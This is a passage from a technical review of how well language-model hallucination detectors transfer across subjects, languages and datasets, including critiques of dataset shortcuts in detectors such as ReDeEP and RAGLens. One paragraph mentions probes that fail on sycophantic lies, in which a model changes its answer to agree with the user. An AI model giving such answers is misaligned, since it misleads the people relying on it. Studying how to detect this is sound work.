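All four detectors did much worse on bills and were almost useless on medical papers. The measure of copying fell in the same way, even though it has no training that could tie it to news, so part of the decline must come from the test data. Only about one sentence in 25 in the medical summaries was unsupported, which makes a high correlation hard to reach. The experts also disagreed about which summaries had errors. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for news, 0.37 for bills and 0.15 for medical papers.

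The types of error also differed. News summaries had more extrinsic errors, while summaries of bills and medical papers more often misrepresented something in the source. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on more news and so had more learned information to add. Errors that reuse the source's terms may also be why copying became a poorer guide.

In Mujahid and colleagues' tests with rewritten summaries, detector scores changed most on court judgments and least on answers drawn from computer science papers. AlignScore was the least stable detector on legal text.

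This evidence on text-only detectors in specialist fields is thin. Ramprasad and colleagues used only 100 summaries per field, all written by models that are now old, and Mujahid and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Neither study compared a detector trained on news with the same detector trained on law or medicine. Researchers have made that comparison more thoroughly for detectors that use internal activations.

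### Hallucination neurons in six subjects

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network made up of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons were enough to predict whether a model would answer a question wrongly. They found these "hallucination neurons" using general-knowledge questions.

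Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons also work in other subjects. They scored neuron j by the size of its contribution:

score = aⱼ × ‖wⱼ‖

Here aⱼ is the activation and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds. A logistic regression classifier took the scores of all the neurons in a model, several hundred thousand of them, as inputs. Its training penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights were the hallucination neurons for that subject. One model had 131 of them for general knowledge.

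Vaddi and Vaddi did this for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets:

- general knowledge, with free-form answers
- law, choosing the correct holding of a court case from five options
- finance, labeling the sentiment of a sentence as one of three types
- science, with school questions that have four options
- moral judgment, with two possible answers
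- computer code, deciding whether a function has a security flaw

"Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, so a wrong sentiment label counts as one. None of the datasets covers medicine.

The table gives the AUROC of each classifier, averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
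| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average was 0.783 on the training subject and 0.563 on the others. Guessing gives 0.5, so the classifiers lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi report a loss of about 28%, which is measured from zero. Code is a poor test of transfer, because the classifiers barely worked on code even when trained on it, but the gap remains without it, with averages of 0.823 and 0.590. The gap appeared in all five models, from 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear trend by model size.

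Detectors transferred best between law and science, with scores of 0.873 and 0.845 on Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects depend on structured reasoning. But these were the only two datasets with multiple-choice questions, so the shared format could explain the result just as well. Every change of subject in this experiment also changed the dataset, and usually the answer format, so the gap can't be attributed to subject matter alone.

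### When a detector ranks answers backwards

Averages near 0.5 can hide large effects in opposite directions. Of the 150 AUROCs, each for a single model on a new subject, 42 were below 0.5. Many of these were close to 0.5 and could be noise, since the test sets had only 26 to 264 questions, but the lowest were too low for that. On Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code got 0.210 on 66 moral questions, half of which were answered wrongly. A classifier that scored those answers at random would usually get between 0.36 and 0.64.

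An AUROC of 0.21 means that a right answer gets a higher hallucination score than a wrong one 79% of the time. A user who had time to check only the highest-scoring answers would mostly check correct ones and trust the wrong ones, which is worse than having no detector.

Reversing the scores would turn 0.21 into 0.79, but you would need labeled answers from the new subject to know that they need reversing. There is also no general rule for when to reverse them, since the classifier trained on law scored 0.256 on moral questions for Phi-3.5-mini but 0.779 for Nemotron-4B.

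Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations for the failure to transfer, which their data can't separate:

- Models may store knowledge of different subjects in different neurons, so that a failure to recall a legal fact involves different neurons from a failure to recall a scientific one.
- Different subjects may need different kinds of reasoning, each with its own neurons that can go wrong.
- A model's confidence may match its accuracy differently in each subject, and the classifiers may have learned this mismatch instead of anything about hallucination itself.

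They favor the first two, partly because a reversed ranking suggests that the same neurons have conflicting roles. But a classifier could also produce a reversed ranking by learning that a particular answer is usually wrong. If "yes" were mostly wrong in the code dataset and mostly right in the moral one, the ranking would reverse even if no neurons had conflicting roles.

The selected neurons are useful signs of a wrong answer within one dataset, but there is little evidence that they cause wrong answers. In another of their experiments, setting the neurons' activations to zero in three of the models changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had no clear effect either. The selection was also unstable. When a classifier was retrained on the same subject with a different random seed, the old and new sets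 shared only 47% of their neurons on average.

### Scores that work until subjects are pooled

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found a failure of a different kind. They studied three scores that come straight from a model's internal state, without a trained classifier. The hidden score is

(1/m) log det(HHᵀ)

where H is a table with one row for each of the m tokens, containing its hidden state at one layer. The score is higher when the hidden states are more spread out. Matrix entropy is another measure of spread, and the attention score measures how much each token draws on itself instead of on earlier tokens.

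The questions were about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list. The researchers made the errors by adding a number to the correct answer, then ran each text through Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUROC for the largest errors, at whichever layer gave the best result.

| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
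| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Pooling the subjects hurt performance so much because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose correct multiplication answers score 10 and wrong ones 11, while correct history answers score 14 and wrong ones 15. The ranking is perfect within each subject, but in the pooled data every correct history answer ranks as more suspicious than every wrong multiplication answer.

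One can estimate the cost. With three subjects of equal size, a third of the pairs of right and wrong answers come from the same subject. In the rest, the subject decides which answer scores higher, so the detector is right half the time:

pooled AUROC ≈ ⅓ × (average AUROC within subjects) + ⅔ × 0.5

For the hidden score, the average within subjects is 0.71, from which the formula gives 0.57, the same as the measured value. The formula gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, also close to the measured values. Differences in the usual level of the scores can therefore explain nearly all the loss from pooling.

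Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. In Yeats and colleagues' slides on the work, the response "4 x 3 is 12" is set against the same sentence with 13, 9 and 15. For a response with score f, the normalized score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. If the original scores 10 and the altered versions 10.6, 11.0 and 11.4, then f* is about −3. A history answer that scores 14, with altered versions at 14.6, 15.0 and 15.4, also gets −3, so the difference between subjects disappears. A wrong answer should not stand out from its altered versions in this way, because most of them are wrong too.

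For the smallest errors, normalization raised the pooled AUROC of the hidden score and matrix entropy by about 40 points, to 0.96, and that of the attention score by 34 points, to 0.89. The activations therefore still contained a usable signal in every subject, but the raw scores obscured it.

But aligning the subjects can't explain the whole gain. On the smallest errors, the raw hidden score averaged 0.68 within subjects, so alignment alone would have raised the pooled score only to about 0.68. The rest of the gain probably comes from removing differences between questions, since each answer is now compared only with other answers to the same question.

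The method would be harder to use outside this experiment. It has to find the answer in the response and produce suitable wrong alternatives, which is easy for a number but not for a claim about the scope of a court ruling. Each alternative also requires another run of the model. The experiment used one model, short template sentences and synthetic errors.

Aligning subjects would not fix the hallucination neuron classifiers either. Their AUROC was low within a single new subject, where every answer has the same offset. Subtracting that offset doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same.

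### Between English and Arabic

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated 772 questions about common misconceptions into Arabic and had six models answer them in both languages. GPT-4o labeled an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted a reference answer, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 91% of a sample. The detector was a small neural network whose inputs described how the model's hidden states and attention changed from layer to layer and how confident the model was in each token.

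The table gives AUROC.

| Model | English to English | Arabic to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Silma | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Detectors on Phi-4-mini lost almost nothing in either direction, while those on Silma fell below chance in both. Alansari and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. Allam and Silma are built mainly for Arabic and may represent the two languages less similarly than the multilingual models do. But detectors on Aya, which is also multilingual, lost 26 points from Arabic to English, so training data can't fully explain the difference.

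Models give Arabic tokens lower probabilities than English ones, so the researchers had already adjusted for scale by converting each input to a standard bell curve separately for each language. The remaining losses must come from something else, such as a feature that points to errors in one language and to correct answers in the other.

The detector trained on English and tested on Arabic had an AUROC of 0.43 for Silma, which is worse than chance. Its F1 was still 0.77 because most of the answers were hallucinated.

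Alansari and colleagues also tested a change of subject within Arabic, using HalluScore, a dataset that includes questions on Arab culture and religion. For four of the six models, a detector trained on the translated questions did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. These results are fragile. For Phi-4-mini, the F1 scores imply that only about nine of the 206 test answers were correct, so the AUROC depends on how the detector ranked those nine.

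### Training in more than one language

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested probes on four models in five languages. The table gives the average AUROC on questions about capitals, for probes that use the models' attention scores.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Trained on all five |
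|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The models answered far fewer questions correctly in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English, but probes trained on those languages still detected errors fairly well. The activations therefore contain signs of error in each language, though a probe trained only on English mostly misses them. A single probe trained on all five languages did nearly as well as separate ones, so one probe can use the signs from all five.

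Some languages may still be harder. On HaluEval with Mistral-7B, the probe-based detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026) scored 98.4% in English, 96.2% in French, 89.1% in Bangla (Bengali) and 78.5% in Amharic. Scores were lower for languages that probably made up less of the model's training data.

Rykov and colleagues provide the best cross-language comparison for text-only detectors. They tested LettuceDetect, the tagger trained on RAGTruth's English examples, on PsiloQA's 14 languages. They measured average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. LettuceDetect scored 54% in English, 33% in Hindi and 31% in Chinese, but 57% in Finnish. These figures aren't directly comparable, because average precision depends on how much of the text is hallucinated.

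A fairer comparison is with the same network trained on PsiloQA. It beat LettuceDetect by 39 points in Hindi, 36 in Chinese and only 9 in Finnish. It also beat it by 27 points in English, where the language had not changed, so much of the loss comes from the change of dataset.

Examples in other languages also help a text-only tagger. Rykov and colleagues trained a multilingual network on one language at a time and on all 14 together. Joint training gave higher average precision in every language. The gain was 17 points for Spanish and 15 for Basque, which each had at most about 2,500 examples, but only 2 for English, which had nearly 23,000.

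## Dataset shortcuts and detectors that read internal activations

Many of the probes in the previous sections did well on their own dataset but little better than guessing on another. They may have relied on a shortcut instead of learning to recognize hallucinations. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in one dataset but has nothing to do with hallucination. An obvious one in RAGTruth is the format of the records behind its business descriptions. These records are in JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks, and most of the descriptions contain an error. A detector can therefore score well on the whole dataset by responding to the braces instead of checking the statements.

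In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues asked how much of the score of ReDeEP, a leading detector, this shortcut could explain.

### What ReDeEP measures

A model that answers from retrieved passages can draw on the passages or on what it learned in training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) argue that hallucinations occur when the model relies too little on the passages and too much on what it learned in training. Their detector estimates how much the model relies on each.

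The external context score uses attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. For each token the model writes, ReDeEP takes the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most and averages their hidden states in the last layer. The score is the similarity between that average and the new token's hidden state. The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward network, where models are thought to store much of their knowledge, changes the prediction of the next token. If a recipe mentions onions and the model writes "cooked onions", the word "cooked" should have a low external context score and a high parametric knowledge score, and ReDeEP should treat both as signs of hallucination.

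Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads had a higher average external context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. But they pooled RAGTruth's three tasks for this comparison. According to Niu and colleagues' counts, business descriptions, which are written from JSON data, make up 48% of the model's hallucinated responses and only 13% of its truthful ones. If the heads score lower on JSON than on ordinary text, whether or not the response is truthful, the averages would differ in much the same way.

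Sun and colleagues also disturbed the heads and networks they had linked to hallucination. This reduced the model's ability to predict truthful responses more than disturbing other heads and networks did. The result supports the idea that these parts help the model use its source, but it doesn't show that the scores can distinguish a wrong description from a correct one.

### A rule that never reads the response

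Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama-2-7B's responses, the rule had an AUROC of 0.7119, compared with 0.7325 for the version of ReDeEP that scores single tokens and 0.7458 for a version that scores longer chunks. Two trained probes, SEP and SAPLMA, had AUROCs of 0.7143 and 0.7037.

The rule's score follows from the number of errors in each task. RAGTruth's test set has 2,700 responses, according to *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on another detector. Dividing them evenly among six generators and three tasks gives 150 responses per generator for each task. Some of Dubanowska and colleagues' classifiers flagged every response in a task, so their precision on that task equals the share of responses with an error. These shares imply that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 123 of its 150 business descriptions, 52 of its answers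 and 51 of its summaries, or 226 of its 450 responses. The other 224, including 27 descriptions, had no hallucinations.

True positive rate = 123/226 = 0.544

False positive rate = 27/224 = 0.121

AUROC = (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.712

The last formula applies because the rule gives only two scores. A random hallucinated response outscores a random clean one when only the hallucinated one is a description, which happens in 47.9% of pairs. The scores are tied in another 46.6% of pairs, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. Adding 0.479 and 0.233 gives 0.712 again.

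ReDeEP did much worse when Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on one task at a time. The table gives the AUROC of ReDeEP's token version for three generators. The rule would score exactly 0.5 on any single task.

| Generator | Business descriptions | Answers | Summaries | All tasks | Rule, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
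| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

With only 27 clean descriptions, random scores would usually give an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, so ReDeEP's 0.40 doesn't necessarily mean that it ranks descriptions backwards.

A detector can score 0.73 overall without reaching 0.65 on any task because the overall figure mostly compares responses from different tasks. Llama-2-7B's 226 hallucinated and 224 clean responses form 50,624 pairs, and only 27% of them match two responses from the same task. If the overall and single-task figures use the same detector scores, ReDeEP ranked about 55% of same-task pairs correctly and about 80% of pairs from different tasks. The rule ranks 79% of the pairs from different tasks correctly. ReDeEP's advantage over guessing therefore comes almost entirely from giving business descriptions higher scores than answers and summaries.

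Probes can easily pick up the same information. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize the JSON task from Llama-2-7B's hidden state at the last token, and it made no ranking errors on the test set (an AUROC of 1.0). This doesn't prove that probes trained to detect hallucinations use the JSON signal, but using it would lower their training loss. The shortcut would be useful in a product that handles the same mix of tasks with the same error rates, but useless in one that only generates business descriptions.

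### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on RAGTruth work on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models wrote new answers, which Llama-3-70B labeled by comparing them with the reference answers. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-2-7B's answers. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifier uses features that a separate network extracts from the hidden states.

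| Detector | Trained or tuned on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| SAE classifier | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The three classifiers in the upper rows lost nearly all their advantage over guessing. ReDeEP had almost no advantage to begin with, since it also scored 0.52 in the test on SQuAD alone.

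Some of these figures probably reflect the choice of threshold more than how well the detector ranks answers. On RAGTruth's answers, the SAE classifier found 41 of the 52 hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 36 of the 98 clean ones. Those rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.7106, which is exactly the AUROC that the paper reports. The researchers therefore seem to have calculated the AUROC from the classifier's yes-or-no flags at a single threshold. The linear probe's figures follow the same pattern, so its score of 0.51 on SQuAD could mean that it ranked the answers fairly well but flagged nearly all or nearly none of them. SAPLMA's and ReDeEP's figures do not follow this pattern, and both were still close to guessing.

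The tests of transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks have a similar weakness. The SAE classifier flagged every response in at least six of the nine combinations of training and test task, including one where it was tested on the task it had trained on. The linear probe scored 0.45 to 0.56 on new tasks, but only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it had trained on. Dubanowska and colleagues had chosen the probe's layer for the three tasks together, so in this comparison it had little accuracy to carry over to new tasks.

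### Two explanations for failed transfer

CH-Wang and colleagues' two explanations for failed transfer call for different remedies. If probes miss a common signal because they learn shortcuts, better training data could fix the problem. If there is no common signal because models represent errors differently in each task, developers would need labeled examples from every task.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that language models represent truth separately for different tasks. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, so a hallucination here means any wrong answer. Their seven datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic (SVAMP and GSM8K). The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, and two other models gave similar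 results.

Probes transferred fairly well among the three general-knowledge datasets but poorly to or from biology and arithmetic. Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' weights. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine similarity of two directions is

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The similarity between two probes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well to each other, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well probes transferred, so it explained about 35% of the variation in transfer.

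They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of their selected numbers, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30%.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space this large would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Low overlap between sparse probes trained on different tasks is also hard to interpret without knowing how much probes trained on the same task overlap. The hallucination neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi identified, for example, changed considerably between training runs on the same subject.

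The experiments with several tasks are better evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. They also trained a separate probe on each of the six datasets and used labels from the seventh to find the best weighted combination, but this also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh. A more flexible detector, made of 16 small neural networks and a component that chooses among them, did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

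A more cautious threshold led probes to accept fewer wrong answers in new tasks, but also far fewer correct ones. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in a new task. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Calibrating the threshold on several other tasks reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers, down from 52%.

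These results don't rule out shortcuts. When the researchers plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was much less visible. That fits their explanation, but it also means a probe can easily identify which dataset an answer comes from. A probe trained on six datasets could learn a different shortcut for each and still fail on a seventh.

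### A better measure of similarity

The cosine may also be misleading. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cosine counts every dimension equally, although hidden states vary much more along some dimensions than others. Two probes can have very different weights on a dimension that hardly varies and still give every text nearly the same score.

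They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose there are two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01. One probe has the weights (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998, because their weights differ only on a dimension that barely changes.

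Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones, or honest responses from lies. Mahalanobis cosine similarity between probes explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another dataset, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) found a similar pattern in other models and in tasks unrelated to truth. The Mahalanobis measure always explained at least 93% of the variation, while ordinary cosine similarity explained only 6% in one case. The paper also proves that the relationship between the Mahalanobis measure and a probe's performance on another dataset should be almost a straight line if the two classes are equally common, are easy to separate and have scores that follow bell curves. The relationship weakens when one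 class is much rarer, as hallucinations often are.

So Azizian and colleagues' low cosines are weak evidence that the probes measure different things. But the new measure doesn't show why transfer fails. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores correlate closely with those of a probe trained for that data will naturally do well there. A low value shows that two probes respond to different features, but not whether those features are shortcuts or separate representations of truth. The calculation also needs labeled examples from the new dataset, which are enough to measure the old probe's accuracy directly.

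### What would tell the explanations apart

One step is to remove known shortcuts and see whether transfer improves. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets, each with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct examples. Detectors trained on either dataset still struggled on the other, which a difference in base rates can't explain.

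However, "hallucination" had almost opposite meanings in the two datasets. In one, the researchers gave the model a passage with an altered fact, such as "human cells have 2 chromosomes." If the model answered "46" from memory, that counted as a hallucination because it contradicted the passage. The other dataset had no passages, and a model hallucinated if false examples in the prompt made it less likely to give a correct answer it could otherwise produce. A detector that perfectly tracked real-world truth would fail on the first dataset. To separate the explanations, researchers have to keep both the labeling rule and the base rate the same.

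A second test is to train on many tasks and leave one out. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a shared signal can exist even if probes trained on single datasets miss it. Their probes transferred well among five kinds of statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one.

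That probe's training data included examples of every kind of lie, so its success fits both explanations. Azizian and colleagues found that adding their seven probes' weights worked about as well as joint training. If the tasks use separate directions, the sum can contain all of them without any shared signal. Only a good score on a task missing from the training data would show that the probe had learned something general, and that score was low in Azizian and colleagues' experiments.

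Even successful transfer needs checking, because two datasets can share a shortcut. For four of the five kinds of statement, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues had one language model write both the true and the false versions. If that model tended to phrase false statements in a certain way, a probe could learn the phrasing from one dataset and use it on the others.

A more direct test would find the directions in the hidden states that identify the dataset, project them out and retrain the probe. If shortcuts were the problem, transfer should improve. If each task has its own representation of truth, the new probe should still work on its own task and still fail on others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues instead projected out the truth directions that worked on all their datasets. They still found other directions that worked well on one dataset and did little better than guessing on the rest.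 Their experiment doesn't show whether those directions represent truth or a peculiarity of the dataset, because they did not remove the information that identifies the dataset.

They also tested the directions by adding them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it answered 1,024 new factual questions. A direction that only tracks a data format should not make correct answers more likely. Most of the dataset-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the direction shared by all datasets reduced it. This is some evidence that dataset-specific directions can be more than shortcuts. The effects were small, averaging 0.05 and −0.07 on a logarithmic scale, or about a 5% increase and a 7% decrease in the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's.

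### RAGLens and its successful transfers

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) reports much better transfer. Its detector, RAGLens, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than the numbers in the hidden state. For example, one feature in Llama-3.1-8B is active when the model writes an unsupported number or date, such as after "at the age of".

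RAGLens records the highest value that each feature reaches in the response. It keeps the 1,000 features that are most informative about the labels in the training data, then adds up a separate learned effect for each one. The table gives the AUROC with Llama-2-7B as the model that reads the text. For the last row, the researchers prompted that model to judge the responses.

| Trained on | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
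|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| No training | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On the AggreFact and TofuEval test sets, the detector trained on RAGTruth scored within 0.03 of the detectors trained on those datasets. The JSON shortcut can't explain this, because both test sets consist entirely of summaries and a detector that only recognized JSON would score 0.5. Xiong and colleagues attribute this result to the variety of tasks in RAGTruth. RAGTruth's training set, with about 15,000 responses, is probably also much larger than the other two.

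The datasets in this transfer test are more similar than their names suggest, because many of RAGTruth's summaries are of CNN/DailyMail articles, which AggreFact also uses. AggreFact mixes CNN/DailyMail summaries with XSum ones, which differ in style and probably in how often they contain errors. A detector could gain part of its score by distinguishing the two kinds of summary, and Xiong and colleagues do not report separate results for each.

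They also tested transfer between RAGTruth's tasks. These results probably cover responses by all six generators, because the same detector's AUROC for RAGTruth as a whole is 0.88 here but 0.84 in a test on Llama-2-7B's responses alone. If so, another possible shortcut is to recognize the style of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made far fewer errors than the other four generators in every task.

Niu and colleagues' counts show how much this could help. The last column below gives the AUROC, over all of RAGTruth, of a rule that scores each response only by how often its generator hallucinates on that task. The other columns are for RAGLens.

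| Tested on | Trained on summaries | Trained on answers | Trained on descriptions | Generator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Answers | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Business descriptions | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On business descriptions, predicting from the generator's identity alone is enough to match RAGLens, even when RAGLens has trained on that task. A rule that uses both the task and the generator would score about 0.84 on all of RAGTruth, not far below RAGLens's 0.88. The best evidence of real transfer is RAGLens's score of 0.83 on answers after training on summaries, which is 0.10 higher than the generator alone can explain and close to the 0.88 it scores when trained on answers.

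### Whether the two papers conflict

Xiong and colleagues find that business descriptions have little in common with the other two tasks. So do Dubanowska and colleagues, who also allow that some detectors may transfer between particular datasets. RAGLens transferred to other summaries, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors had to transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD's short answers, which a language model, not people, had labelled. Neither paper tested RAGLens on SQuAD.

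The results for RAGTruth's separate tasks do conflict. Dubanowska and colleagues' SAE classifier was at chance on answers after training on summaries, while RAGLens scored 0.83. Both seem to have used the same public autoencoder for Llama-2-7B, so the features themselves can't be the reason. The detectors differ in how they use them:

- Dubanowska and colleagues took each feature's value at the last token, or its highest value anywhere in the prompt and response. With the second method, a feature that responds to JSON is active in every business description, which makes the shortcut easy to learn. RAGLens uses only the response, although its hidden states can still carry information about the prompt.
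- They kept 4,096 features, selected by the difference between average values in hallucinated and clean examples. RAGLens kept 1,000 and could learn a curved relationship for each.
- Their classifier's figures depend on a threshold, and RAGLens's apparently do not.
- They tested only Llama-2-7B's responses, so their classifier could not benefit from recognizing the generator.

The baselines differ as well. Xiong and colleagues compare the transfer results with a model's untrained judgments, which were close to guessing, so beating them proves little. Dubanowska and colleagues' rule is a harder baseline, and RAGLens beats it on Llama-2-7B's own responses, with an AUROC of 0.84 to the rule's 0.71. Answers and summaries had almost the same error rate there, so knowing the task can't raise the score much above 0.71. RAGLens must therefore have learned to distinguish good and bad responses within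 at least one task. Separate scores for each task and generator would show how much of the transfer doesn't depend on recognizing the task or generator.

### Tests for shortcuts

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend first defining hallucination precisely, because a detector has no clear target without a definition. They then propose five tests.

The first check is to compare the detector with simple rules based on features of the training set. For RAGTruth, these rules would use the task and, if the test includes several generators, the generator. Response length is another candidate, since Dubanowska and colleagues note that common measures of a model's uncertainty correlate with it.

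The detector should also beat a plain linear probe. On Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses, a linear probe outscored ReDeEP overall (0.80 to 0.73) and on each of the three tasks.

Third, researchers should train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Methods without trained weights need the same check if they have settings to tune. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.50 with the settings chosen for RAGTruth.

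The fourth test is logical consistency. A detector of false statements that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France". Earlier work that Dubanowska and colleagues cite found that SAPLMA fails this test, possibly because it had learned to recognize sentences that are true and contain no negation. The test suits detectors of factual errors best. An equivalent test for a detector that checks text against a source would negate a supported sentence and leave the source unchanged.

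Finally, a detector should be able to mark which words are wrong. A detector that only recognizes the task cannot tell whether "free WiFi" or "outdoor seating" is the error in a restaurant description. Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no detector based purely on activations that had been tested this way, but Ridder and colleagues have since tested Obeso and colleagues' probes on single tokens.

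## Thresholds, error rates and labels that change between datasets

A detector can fail on new data even when it still ranks hallucinated texts above clean ones. Its scores may all have risen or fallen while the threshold stayed the same, or hallucinations may have become rarer. The new annotators may also follow a different labeling rule, so that predictions that were correct under the old rule are counted as wrong.

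### One threshold for two kinds of summary

Tang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset when they tested detectors on AggreFact. These detectors score how well the source text supports a summary, and a summary passes if its score is above the threshold. For every detector with a threshold, the average threshold was higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, whether the summaries came from old or new systems.

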